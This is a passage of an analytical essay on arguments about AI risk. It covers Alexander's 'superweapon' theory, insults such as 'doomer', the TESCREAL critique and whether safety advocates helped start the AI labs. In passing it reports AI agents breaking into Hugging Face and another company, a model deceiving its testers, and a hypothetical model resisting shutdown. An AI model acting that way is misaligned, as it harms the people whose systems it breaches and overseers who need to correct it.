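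Two other studies that Keita and colleagues summarise support the same conclusion. In Switzerland's 2009 referendum on banning minarets, support for the ban was higher where newspapers had over-reported violent crimes by foreigners compared with those by natives. Without that bias, the national vote for the ban would have been an estimated 4.1 percentage points lower. In the United States, the Associated Press news agency stopped using the term "illegal immigrant" in 2013, and people more exposed to newspapers that relied on its articles became less likely to support strict immigration policies. A third study, from Italy, is less favourable to Alexander's theory. Television channels that carried a disproportionate amount of crime news strongly affected how people saw crime but had no significant effect on their concern about immigration, which suggests that bad news does not automatically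 change how people see a group.

A superweapon's effect also depends on what readers already think. In a study from the Weizenbaum Institute, participants with xenophobic attitudes found crime reports especially credible if the suspects were foreign nationals. Those with hardly any such attitudes found these reports less credible than reports that mentioned a German suspect or gave no origin. A superweapon may therefore do more to harden people already hostile to a group than to turn its sympathizers against it.

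All this research is about immigrants, and most of it is about violent crime, which frightens people more than a bad blog post about AI does. The findings make Alexander's first step plausible for other groups, but the studies didn't measure it for them. They also didn't test whether defeating a bad argument protects people against a good one.

Better information would not always help, either. Alexander quotes a men's rights blog, The Spearhead, which agreed that not all women are "skanks" or gold-diggers but argued that marrying a bad one does so much harm that a man has to turn away good ones too. In the example above, avoiding everyone in group A makes sense if the harm from dealing with one offender is more than 99 times the benefit from dealing with one honest member. A reader who knows that 99% of the group are innocent can still decide this way. But the calculation gives the same answer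 for group B, so anyone who applies it only to A is still relying on the labels.

### Why people defend allies they disagree with

Alexander concluded that people under this kind of attack have to defend members of their group whose conduct they dislike. His Russian Jew may disapprove of what Israel does, but if the neighbours won't distinguish him from the Israelis, he has an interest in defending them. Alexander used to think political parties were stupid, and wanted others to judge him on his own beliefs. He now saw that he could not decide how others judged him. If they think of him as a liberal, whatever liberals do will reflect on him.

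The superweapon argument is a theory of how coalitions form. In Alexander's account, opponents determine much of who ends up allied with whom by treating different people as the same, whereas in Pinsof's alliance theory people choose their own allies.

Suppose that a person loses 1 unit of reputation by defending an embarrassing ally and 10 units by being discredited along with the ally. Defending the ally is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of being discredited by more than ten percentage points. If outsiders can already tell the two apart, and that chance is only 5%, the person has no reason to defend the ally. If defending the ally would lower the chance from 60% to 40%, the person saves an expected 2 units by giving up 1. The theory therefore predicts that a group will protect its worst members most when outsiders have the most trouble telling members apart.

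It also suggests how the problem reinforces itself. An outsider who sees moderates defending an extremist will reasonably assume their views are closer to the extremist's than they are. One early commenter on Slate Star Codex concluded that hardly any group would be able to police its own extremists.

People who share an opponent do not always defend one another. AI safety advocates, including Hashim, attacked Anthropic's draft bill even though Sacks was already using the company to discredit calls for regulation. They may have thought that lawmakers could tell a campaign group from a company, or that a weak law would harm them more than a public quarrel.

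### The right to complain

Alexander saw that his argument could silence people with real grievances. He imagined the Westboro Baptists throwing bricks through an atheist's window. When the atheist asks for help, other religious people say that talking about Westboro makes them look bad. The atheist replies, "I just want them to stop throwing bricks through my window." In Alexander's view, people have a right not to be discredited by unfair tactics, and victims of an unrepresentative member of a group have a right to complain even though the complaint will hurt the rest of the group. He called these "equal and opposite problems" and gave no rule for deciding between them.

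Without such a rule, a group can use the argument to dismiss almost any criticism. On Alexander's account, a critic who says "some men" is generalising in much the same way as one who says "men", only more politely. A group could also object to every true report about a bad member, since any such report could be part of a superweapon. A commenter called bem wrote that people often say "not all men" alongside other points that are really meant to get others to drop the subject.

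The Saxon newspaper reduced an unfair association by adding information about other offenders, which suggests a better remedy than silence. A critic of a group can similarly say how common the conduct is and whether people outside the group do it too. Critics who don't know can name the person responsible and leave the group out, unless the group was involved. For example, the atheist can fairly name Westboro, because the church sends the people with the bricks.

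Members of the group can also help. Another commenter, Adelene, pointed out that people who say "not all men" are often asked, "what are you doing about the guys who are doing the thing?" Someone with a good answer might solve part of the original problem and defuse the superweapon too, though Adelene had never seen this happen.

A superweapon can form without anyone planning it, despite what the word suggests. In the Russian story, the priest, the people who complain about bankers and the people who report the murder have no plan and act for their own reasons. If ten writers each publish one true story about a different offender in group A, readers will be misled just as much whether or not the writers have ever spoken to one another. The writers' intentions affect how much they are to blame, and calling their work a campaign requires evidence of intent, such as messages between them or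 payments from the same source.

A single writer's fairness is easier to check. A fair critic will usually object to the same conduct in people outside the group, and will be satisfied if the offender stops. A fair critic also won't use a bad example to avoid answering the group's argument. O'Neil's treatment of LessWrong looks poor on this last test, because she dwelt on the Roko's basilisk thought experiment and never answered the case for worrying about extinction. This makes her essay an example of a weak man argument, but one such essay does not amount to a campaign against the group.

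People who complain about superweapons can make the same mistake. Anyone who says "they" are building one treats many separate critics as a single hostile group and takes its worst members as evidence of what the others want. Alexander came close to doing this. His evidence about feminists was a post on a website called Bitchtopia, a Tumblr page and a popular abbreviation for "not all men are like that". Bitchtopia may be no more typical of feminism than Westboro is of religion. He did try to be fair by also quoting The Spearhead.

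### "Doomer" and "AI ethicist" as insults

In arguments about AI, "doomer" is an insult for someone who warns of extinction. It covers people who put the chance at 5% and people who are nearly certain, and both Anthropic's safety researchers and people who want to shut Anthropic down. A critic can attach several fair criticisms to the word. Some of these people took Roko's basilisk seriously, some work for companies that may profit from regulation, and Transformer traced a violent attack to warnings of doom. None of these criticisms affects whether a researcher is right that a particular model deceives its testers, but she may first have to explain that she isn't like the people they describe.

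Unlike "doomer", "AI ethicist" is also a job title that people use for themselves. The term is neutral, so its force as an insult depends on what listeners already associate with it. Some opponents of AI exaggerate how much water data centres use or dismiss extinction as industry hype, and O'Neil speculated about futurists' teenage sex lives. If listeners come to see this as typical of AI ethicists, they will be less willing to listen to one who has careful figures on biased crime-risk scores. She can hardly deny being an AI ethicist, whereas someone called a doomer can answer that she puts the chance of doom at 5%.

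Both insults therefore fit the first part of Alexander's pattern, and one is about as plausible a superweapon as the other. The final step, in which the individual is trapped, depends on who has power over her. A grant committee or employer that despises "doomers" can do real harm to someone who worries about extinction, as can one that despises "AI ethicists" to someone who studies bias. But both labels refer to people's views or work, which critics are entitled to judge, and neither group's position is close to that of Jews under the czars.

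An experiment could measure how much the labels damage credibility. Some participants would read several true stories about badly behaved "doomers" or "AI ethicists", while others would read unrelated news. Everyone would then rate the same sound argument about AI, which the researchers would attribute at random to a doomer, an AI safety researcher, an AI ethicist or a computer scientist. If the stories about doomers lowered the argument's rating when it was attributed to an AI safety researcher, the stories would have discredited someone they did not mention. If ratings fell only when the argument was attributed to a "doomer", and fell just as far among people who had read unrelated news, the insulting label alone would be causing the drop.

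## What a speaker's race, sex and class can show about their views of AI

Critics have used the label "affluent white man", as O'Neil did with her four groups, to explain why some people fear extinction and others fear a biased risk score. But unlike "doomer" or "AI ethicist", the label doesn't describe what someone thinks or does for a living. Two other critiques of this kind, one written before O'Neil's essay and one after, make a better case than hers.

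### Crawford on whose fears get heard

Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied the social effects of AI, published hers, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, in The New York Times the year before O'Neil's. She wrote that warnings from Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars, and called the hand-wringing a distraction from discrimination that was already happening.

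Unlike O'Neil, Crawford described her cases in some detail in The New York Times (2016). Google's photo app had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, Nikon's camera software had misread Asian people as blinking, and Hewlett-Packard's webcam software had trouble recognising dark skin. She blamed the data, because a system trained mostly on white faces will do worse on others. A more serious case was software that predicts which defendants will commit further crimes, which the news organisation ProPublica had just investigated. Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged as high-risk, and white defendants were twice as likely as black defendants to be wrongly rated low-risk.

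Her argument about identity takes up only a few lines, which Boing Boing quoted. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men. She suggested that the biggest threat for them was perhaps an artificially intelligent "apex predator", but that the threats had already arrived for people who faced bias.

Crawford assumes, without saying so, that people notice the dangers that could affect them. A rich white man has little to fear from a crime-risk score, so he worries about a dangerous superintelligence instead. This may well explain why such men talk about superintelligence so much. It doesn't make a dangerous superintelligence any less likely, and Crawford didn't say in these lines that it did. Her conclusion about where attention should go also depends on the claim that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other, and there is little evidence for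 that.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), an overview of the quarrel between the two camps, quotes a sharper version from the ethics side, that elites are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". If so, even a completely selfish billionaire would be worrying about a danger that also threatens the job applicant and the prisoner.

### The TESCREAL paper

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works on algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published a more ambitious critique in 2024. They asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task, and pointed to seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL.

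| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, prominent in the 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | A superhuman intelligence is coming, perhaps from AI that improves itself |
| Cosmism | Our descendants should colonise space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better and make better decisions |
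| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future matter enormously in ethics |

The acronym began as shorthand. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres explained that they could hardly mention Bostrom without listing his ties to nearly every movement in the table, and doing this for each person made the paper unmanageable.

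*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the historical argument. It starts with Francis Galton, whose followers wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. A second wave of eugenics appeared once genetic engineering made this seem possible within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. Torres says that first-wave eugenicists developed it, reasoning that anyone who could perfect humanity might as well go beyond it. The other movements in the bundle are close to transhumanism and share many of its members.

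As evidence about the present, Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by leading figures, and point to a preoccupation with IQ and to support for Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. They also say that current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into these movements. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, concludes that the values behind much of the push for AGI come from eugenics, and that its prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI. It says the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps their makers avoid accountability.

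Gebru and Torres also make an argument about engineering. In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they say that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test an undefined one such as AGI. A hospital can check a program that reads X-rays against X-rays whose diagnosis it knows. Nobody can write the equivalent list of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. This argument would be just as good no matter who had started the race to AGI. Many people who fear extinction make a similar one, that companies are building something whose safety they can't check.

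The paper mainly attacks the building of AGI, and it criticizes people who warn against AGI only because they belong to the same movements as the people building it. Torres told Truthdig's audience that these movements contain accelerationists and doomers, who imagine much the same utopia but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everybody. Anyone deciding whether to worry about extinction needs to know which side has the better estimate, and the two sides' common intellectual origins don't show that.

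In *Whose Safety?*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the "humanity" these movements promise to save does not really include black and other marginalised people, and that anti-blackness is itself a catastrophe. Someone could accept this and still think extinction likely. The argument is about which harms should be called catastrophes, and the probability of extinction doesn't settle that.

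### Replies to the paper

*The "TESCREAL" Bungle* mostly answers Torres's other writings, but several of Brennan's points apply to the paper too. Brennan grants that the label has a use. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. Similarly, a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats argue would notice that both wanted to choose their leaders by voting.

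Brennan complains that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. A person can find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing and have no interest in becoming posthuman. The paper is more careful than this complaint suggests. According to Jaiswal, it acknowledges that not everybody who wants AGI subscribes to these ideologies. But Gebru and Torres had trouble saying what the movements in the bundle had in common. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru said that the last three need not involve transhumanism, and suggested that the common thread was utilitarian, a wish to maximise some total amount of good. Torres replied that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but that one could be an effective altruist or a longtermist without it. On their account, then, the movements overlap in people and money, which may be important, but share no belief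 that every member has to hold.

Brennan's best argument is that the quarrel is largely about facts. Someone who thinks AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about the climate, whatever either of them thinks of longtermism. Brennan also points out that Torres wants a moratorium on AI research. Yudkowsky wants roughly the same thing, although Torres treats him as a leading example of the ideology. But Brennan then looks for motives too, and traces Torres's whole critique to a rejection of technological progress. Torres has called for slowing or halting innovation, which is a good reason to doubt Torres's plans for society but has no bearing on the history of transhumanism.

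*Against TESCREALISM*, a ruder blog post, replies to an earlier Twitter thread in which Torres defended the grouping. It compares the acronym to "Demotism", an imaginary ideology that includes every system whose rulers claim to rule for the people. An opponent of democracy could call fascism and communism Demotist and use their crimes to condemn democracy too. The post also accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, which is judging an idea by where it came from, as if a man were a eugenicist because his great-great-grandfather was one.

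Both objections are sound against guilt by ancestry but weaker against evidence about living people. If leading longtermists cite Murray with approval, that reflects on them regardless of who founded the movement. But to show that such attitudes are pervasive, a critic would have to count how many longtermists hold them and compare the result with, say, economists or philosophers of similar age and background. A collection of shocking quotations can't show this, for the same reasons that a superweapon is misleading.

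### What people harmed by a system can know

The best philosophical case for asking who is speaking comes from standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argued that inquiry should start from the lives of marginalised people. She called the result "strong objectivity" and thought traditional science achieved only a weak kind. The reasoning is that researchers who resemble one another may share mistaken assumptions, which they won't notice when they check each other's work.

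The central claim of standpoint theory, which Wylie (2003) calls the inversion thesis in *Why Standpoint Matters*, is that people whom a social system oppresses may know some things better than people it favours, because of what they typically experience and how they understand it. Critics say that the theory has to treat all members of an oppressed group as alike and that it gives them too much authority, as Wylie and Sismondo report in *Standpoint Theory*. But the thesis is only that they may have an advantage, which Wylie (2012), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, limits to "a number of respects". Standpoint theorists also commonly distinguish a person's social position from a standpoint, which takes thought and effort to reach. Some of them hold that a man can reach a feminist standpoint.

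Crawford's webcam is the most convincing example of the idea. A customer with dark skin finds the fault within a minute, while a team of light-skinned engineers could use the software for years without noticing it. Similarly, the Black and Latino residents of Joliet who had spent years fighting warehouse pollution knew things about living beside industry that a data centre's planners might not.

The crime-risk software is a harder case. A defendant may know that her score rests on an error, such as somebody else's arrest, but she doesn't know how often the software makes mistakes about white defendants. ProPublica could find the disparity only by comparing many people. Finding it also doesn't reveal its cause, as an invented example shows. Suppose the software rates everybody in two groups of 100 people as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of those rated high are arrested again, as are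 10% of those rated low, so a rating means the same in each group. But one group has more people rated high than the other.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings | 80 | 20 |
| High ratings, arrested again | 48 | 12 |
| Low ratings, arrested again | 2 | 8 |
| Total not arrested again | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, had a high rating | 32 (64%) | 8 (10%) |

A harmless person in group X is more than six times as likely to get a high rating, even though the rating is equally accurate for both groups in the sense judges would probably care about. Better data on X would not necessarily remove the gap, which comes from the difference in arrests. No amount of experience with the courts would reveal this arithmetic, but experience does bear on the figures that go into it. The software's makers might take arrests as a measure of crime, while residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood know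 how easily people there get arrested for things that police elsewhere would ignore. If such arrests account for much of the difference, the ratings are less accurate than they look.

Identity can guide a researcher to people with evidence that others lack, but only if the evidence comes from experience and the people asked have had that experience. A black professor with no experience of criminal courts may know less about risk scores than a white public defender who sees them every week. Other people also need some way to check the evidence these people give.

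Extinction is different because nobody has experienced it. Whether future systems will escape human control depends on how they work and behave. The people who build and test them have the most direct evidence about this, because of their jobs rather than their race or sex. People whom institutions have treated as expendable may still know whom the owners of a powerful machine are likely to protect and whom they will sacrifice. O'Neil's insult that her enthusiasts would put hardware in their brains because they had never been oppressed implies this point. But the point concerns what people will do with AI they control, and is much less relevant to AI that nobody controls.

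### Blind spots without types of people

A speaker's identity may also be a reason to expect blind spots. In Boston Review, O'Neil said the enthusiasts think that racism, sexism and politics are problems for technology to solve, and would like to program the next government themselves. If so, they might easily overlook the people their software harms. A critic who suspects this still has to find the oversight in what the enthusiasts propose, and check that other people don't make it as often.

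The 2017 commenter complained that O'Neil had described types of people, and thought she could have described incentives instead. One of the suggestions was that optimists are more likely to become entrepreneurs. Suppose a technology will bring 10 units of benefit, and people's estimates are spread evenly between 5 and 15, so that the average estimate is right. If only those who expect more than 12 units start companies, the founders' average estimate is 13.5, which is 35% too high. This error depends only on the founders' estimates and doesn't require any of them to be lying or stupid.

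The same calculation applies to people who warn of an AI catastrophe. If estimates of its probability range evenly from 0 to 20%, and only people above 15% make a career of preventing it, the average estimate in that profession will be 17.5%, against 10% for everyone. Researchers who study bias presumably also think bias is a bigger problem than the average person does. A listener can allow for this selection without knowing anyone's race. The selection doesn't show which estimate is right, since the true risk could be 1% or 19%.

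The commenter's other suggestion was that the public depends on private innovators, who tend to work on the problems that affect them most. This was closer to what O'Neil and Crawford wanted to say. It explains why rich men fund research into ageing, which O'Neil mocked, and it would apply to rich women too. It also suggests remedies such as public money for the problems that innovators ignore, whereas calling the innovators white and male suggests only replacing them with other people, who would have their own incentives.

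Describing incentives is also fairer because people can respond with evidence. A founder can't change the fact that he read Robert Heinlein as a teenage boy, but he can show that he sold his shares, or that his forecasts were also poor for technologies he disliked.

### Why identity cannot refute a warning

Some critics go further and treat a speaker's identity as a refutation of their views. *Views on AI aren't binary* reports that some in AI ethics think the influence of the TESCREAL ideologies undermines the intellectual legitimacy of research on aligning AI with human aims. Alexander accused O'Neil of similar reasoning, saying she had concluded that no singularity would come because the people expecting one were privileged.

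A speaker's identity cannot refute an argument, because different people can make the same argument. Suppose a wealthy white man argues that a certain model will resist being switched off, and a poor black woman publishes the identical argument the next day, with the same test results. If his identity refuted the argument and hers did not, the same results would both be and not be good evidence about the model. Judging the argument therefore requires looking at the test results. If he offers no results and simply asks people to trust him, his record and interests are relevant, because he is offering his own word as evidence.

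Judging a view by its intellectual ancestry fails in a similar way. Galton, with whom the TESCREAL story begins, also worked out the statistics of correlation and regression. Researchers who measure bias in algorithms use methods that descend from his, and his eugenics does not make their findings false.

History can still help a critic decide which premises to examine. Gebru and Torres are right to be suspicious of "intelligence" as a single quantity that people, and then machines, have more or less of. If an argument for superintelligence relies on that idea and the idea is wrong, the argument is weakened. But this criticism of the premise would apply equally to an author with no links to eugenics. It also doesn't affect the many warnings that don't rely on the premise. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were dangerous because they could break into computers, however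 one ranks their intelligence.

### Counting who worries

A test of O'Neil's demographic claims has to distinguish the percentage of people worried about AI who are women from the percentage of women who are worried about AI. People often confuse the two.

Suppose 30% of women and 20% of men worry about an AI catastrophe. Among 500 women and 500 men, 150 women and 100 men would worry, so 60% of the worriers would be women. In a research field with 200 women and 800 men, the same percentages would give 60 women and 160 men, so 73% of the worriers would be men. O'Neil could therefore be right that most of the organised singularity worriers are men even if women are more likely to worry, both in the field and among the public. A poll that found women more worried than men would not refute her, or show that AI safety groups represent the public.

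A poll that asked only how worried people are about AI would group O'Neil's singularity worriers and worried sceptics with people worried about their jobs or electricity bills. To test her scheme, a poll would have to ask separately whether respondents expect AI to surpass people and what they fear. Comparisons by race would also have to allow for income, since a difference that looks racial may come from having a job that could be automated.

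People on both sides have relied on looser evidence. One reader in 2017 liked O'Neil's scheme but was sure, without giving numbers, that many women and people of colour worried about machines displacing humanity. *Against TESCREALISM* says that 72% of effective altruists are on the left or centre-left. That is useful against a critic who had called the TESCREAL movements right-wing, but a movement can be left-wing and still consist mostly of well-off white men. Accurate figures would show who has joined the argument and whose experience it may be missing, but not whether a catastrophe is likely.

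### A map drawn by claims

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) also charts people on two axes, but it doesn't show their race or sex. It sorts them by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations.

Kapoor and colleagues call people who see AI's power but not the bottlenecks technological determinists. Many AI chief executives are determinists. So are some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think the main way to keep society safe is to slow the technology down. The opposite group sees the bottlenecks and wants to protect existing institutions from AI. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously, and they think too few people do. For example, determinists expect superintelligence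 to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and their opponents answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and ask how to make the trials faster.

Their map puts an executive and a protester side by side because they agree about something, despite their difference in wealth. A person can also move across the map by changing their mind. The map is not neutral, though, because hardly anyone would admit to not taking bottlenecks seriously, and its makers put themselves in the most attractive square, as O'Neil did.

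A safety advocate could also object that bottlenecks delay benefits more reliably than they delay harm. A new drug must pass trials before it helps anyone, but someone can release a pathogen without approval. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this objection, since they want society to become more resilient to such attacks and call this the most neglected defence. How much protection it would give depends on facts about pathogens, hospitals and computer networks.

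Some of Kapoor and colleagues' own claims can be tested in the same way. They believe AI is improving much faster at tasks whose answers are easy to check than at open-ended ones, which matters because many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will take over AI research. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the trials regularly with better models, and if reviewers start accepting the papers, they will have to revise part of their account.

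## Whether the people who warn about AI are gathering the power

Kapoor and colleagues' map groups AI executives with the people who protest outside their offices, because both expect AI to transform society. The commenter who asked in 2017 which side was building the superweapons also grouped the people building AI with those worried about it, and contrasted them with people who had written some magazine articles.

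An article can be a weapon in Alexander's sense because it attacks a reputation, but it does harm only if readers believe it and have something to withhold from the target, such as a job, a grant or a vote. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner would be a weapon in the ordinary sense, and it would work whatever people thought of the owner. Several of the people most afraid of a machine that could overpower everybody were trying to build one. They could be right that they were being slandered, but the people slandering them may also have been right to worry about the machine, and O'Neil's critics in 2017 said little about that.

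Elon Musk is an example of someone who warned about AI and then helped to develop it. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (Hoffman, 2017) quotes a magazine profile in which Musk tells Demis Hassabis of DeepMind that people need a colony on Mars, partly as a refuge if AI turns on humanity. Hassabis, who is already trying to build a superintelligence, replies that the AI would follow them there. Musk then helped to found OpenAI.

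### How the warnings helped to start the labs

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had been an early member of LessWrong and had given talks about the dangers of AGI, according to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026). Ngo worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, and he includes himself in much of his criticism.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which both men worried about power as well as accidents. Musk thought it safer to have many AIs than a few. Altman wanted everyone to have the technology, so that no single entity would become vastly more powerful than any human. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute and started Anthropic, saying they would put safety first. Prominent people in AI safety recommended that engineers apply there,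 and sympathetic billionaires invested.

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman is a good source on why he helped start OpenAI, but he is less reliable on whether Yudkowsky mattered more than everyone else, and he may have enjoyed making that claim about a critic of his company.

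It doesn't follow that Yudkowsky is responsible for what the labs did. If a doctor warns that somebody could make a virus more contagious, and a reader opens a laboratory to do it, the warning is one of the laboratory's causes. The doctor's blame depends on whether he could have foreseen this, whether he encouraged it, and what he did when he found out. Yudkowsky's record is mixed. In the early 2000s his institute hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself, which invited others to try. Later it kept its research private by default for fear of speeding up AI, as Ngo acknowledges, and Yudkowsky now wants work on superintelligence stopped.

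The warnings probably had more effect on who built advanced AI, and when, than on whether anyone built it. Ngo rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, arguing that the steadily falling cost of computing would have let others build them.

### Why believers in AI risk attacked OpenAI

Some of the earliest attacks on OpenAI came from people who accepted the arguments for worrying about AI. Alexander published one within days of the launch. In it, he imagined a group of rich and learned people in 1920 who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb. They discovered a bomb that anybody could make from car parts and sent instructions to every household. But a bomb built slightly wrong would blow up half the world, and people blew up both halves within a week.

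Alexander's argument for comparing this to OpenAI starts with how hard AI is to control. Software rarely does what its developers intend the first time. If Google Maps sends drivers over a cliff, Google can fix it, but an AI more capable than its developers might prevent them from fixing it. A careful developer, whom Alexander calls Dr. Good, therefore needs time for testing. A developer who skips testing, Dr. Amoral, wins any fair race. He argues that the only hope is for the best researchers to join Dr. Good and build a long lead, which they would lose by publishing their discoveries.

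Suppose a lab needs two years of testing to be confident in a dangerous system. With a three-year lead, it can finish the tests and still be first. If a rival is six months behind, the lab can do only a quarter of the testing before the rival catches up. If the lab publishes everything it knows, its lead is close to zero, and the most impatient person who can afford the computers decides how much testing anyone does.

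Alexander granted that openness could prevent a monopoly, but he thought the benefit far too small to justify the risk. He wrote that governments would break up a company that became too powerful, and that even a company that secretly overtook the government would be a lesser evil: "So Google takes over the world? Fine." He was partly joking, and added that he would prefer constitutional limited government. People like O'Neil, who already thought that technology companies had too much power over ordinary lives, would not have been reassured. Anyone who ranks extinction far above every other danger will accept a lot of concentrated power to avoid it.

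OpenAI stopped giving away its best models years ago, contrary to what Alexander assumed. AI has also so far improved more gradually than he feared, since he thought a machine might go from a cow's intelligence to far beyond a human's within a month. His worry about control has held up better, given that OpenAI's own agents broke into another company in July 2026.

Hoffman argued in 2017 that OpenAI made things worse whether or not its research led towards superintelligence. If it did, a second strong lab would turn DeepMind's comfortable lead into a race, and each lab would have a reason to skip tests because it trusted itself more than its rival. If the research led elsewhere, OpenAI would draw money and talented people away from those working on the long-term problem. Hoffman considered the second case more likely, but ChatGPT and what followed make the first look more likely now.

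His best evidence for the second case was that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that took the danger seriously, had just made the largest grant in its history, to OpenAI. The grant was larger than the combined total of the foundation's recent grants to four organisations devoted to AI's dangers. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. The foundation hoped that Karnofsky would be a good influence on OpenAI, which it didn't think was short of money.

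A board seat gave less power than it appeared to. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, an OpenAI board that included people close to the safety movement dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave with him, and he was back within a week.

Hoffman cited OpenAI's founding again in October 2017, when he defended O'Neil. He wrote that practically every credible argument about AI risk implied that OpenAI's announced mission was exactly wrong, so using those arguments to predict the behavior of people worried about AI would often give badly wrong answers. This is a fair criticism of Musk, Altman and Open Philanthropy, but not of the people who had made the arguments, several of whom objected to OpenAI. Musk had read Bostrom and reached a different conclusion than Bostrom did.

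### Building it before somebody worse does

Jessica Taylor's 2019 essay on AI forecasts briefly described how fear of a rival turns into a weapons programme. During the Cold War, the US Air Force claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim was false, but it helped to justify building more American ones. In computing, Taylor pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which set out in 1982 to create intelligent machines and largely failed. Americans feared falling behind, so a group of companies formed a research consortium and the Defense Department began its own large programme.

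In each case, somebody says that a rival is close to a decisive weapon, that being second would be terrible, and that they should therefore get the money to be first. Outsiders can't check the claim about the rival. The rival hears about the new programme and makes the same argument at home. Nobody has to be lying, though the Air Force had an obvious interest in believing its own figures. This pattern is a reason to check the claim but doesn't refute it, because sometimes the rival is ahead.

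According to Ngo, people who feared AI ended up on every side of the race to build it. While at OpenAI, Amodei pushed for larger language models, partly so that researchers would have a model capable enough to discuss human values with. As Ngo understands it, Amodei was also trying to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Another safety researcher, Geoffrey Irving, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he persuaded colleagues that they were falling behind and helped start the company's first large language model. Anthropic later justified its work as a way to beat OpenAI or China.

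Safety researchers also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made such models pleasant to use and chatbots much better products. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The researchers studied the method as a first step towards supervising AI more capable than people. Ngo says ChatGPT grew out of two earlier OpenAI projects, one that used this method and one that some of its builders had justified as a way to make models more honest. ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into the field.

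People disagree about how much the method mattered. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had just trained it on examples of good dialogue. Ngo replies that OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained with human feedback to one more than a hundred times its size that had only learned from examples. A colleague of Ngo's pointed out that the comparison probably favors the small model, because OpenAI trained it to please those same raters. The result still suggests the method helped a good deal.

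Ngo's account is most damaging to the excuse that someone else would have done the work anyway. At OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the most likely "someone else" was another group of researchers who also said they were worried about AI and gave the same excuse. This is the reverse of the town campaign described earlier, because labs that all expect one another to continue will all continue. The labs needed a public commitment to change these expectations, and for years nobody made one.

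Some researchers argued that if AI is weak only because nobody has invested in it, a sudden burst of investment later could produce a dangerous jump, so it is safer to make the easy progress now. This could be true of a particular shortage. But Ngo noticed people using the argument to justify speeding up investment, algorithms and public understanding, always assuming that something else would slow AI down later, which can't happen if people speed up every input.

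He isn't sure that faster progress has been bad for the world. But he argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they say they want shouldn't have great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account. He concludes that the researchers trying to align AI with human aims have "lost any moral right to try to gain power on altruistic grounds".

That goes too far as a judgement of the whole field. A member of a Prague research group replied to Ngo that in early 2023 his group had thought of several ways to make language models more capable, but published none of them and worked on theory instead. He said the group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He added that most of the people Ngo praises for their integrity joined a powerful lab and became known by leaving it. If he is right, outsiders who judge the field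 by its famous members will overestimate how much of it sought power.

### Ngo's charge against the whole movement

Two years earlier, while still at OpenAI, Ngo made a broader and milder charge. His *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. The community raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to shape the values AI systems learn, prefers to hire and fund people who share its worries, keeps some research and models secret, and recruits students. Ngo stressed that this didn't make anyone selfish or the strategies wrong.

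Every movement seeks power to some degree, but Ngo thought the AI safety movement did so more than most advocacy groups. Its members judge actions by their results, and power is useful for getting almost any result. They also believe that time is short and that nobody else will act soon enough. They have concentrated on persuading members of the elite, who resemble one another, instead of building a broad membership.

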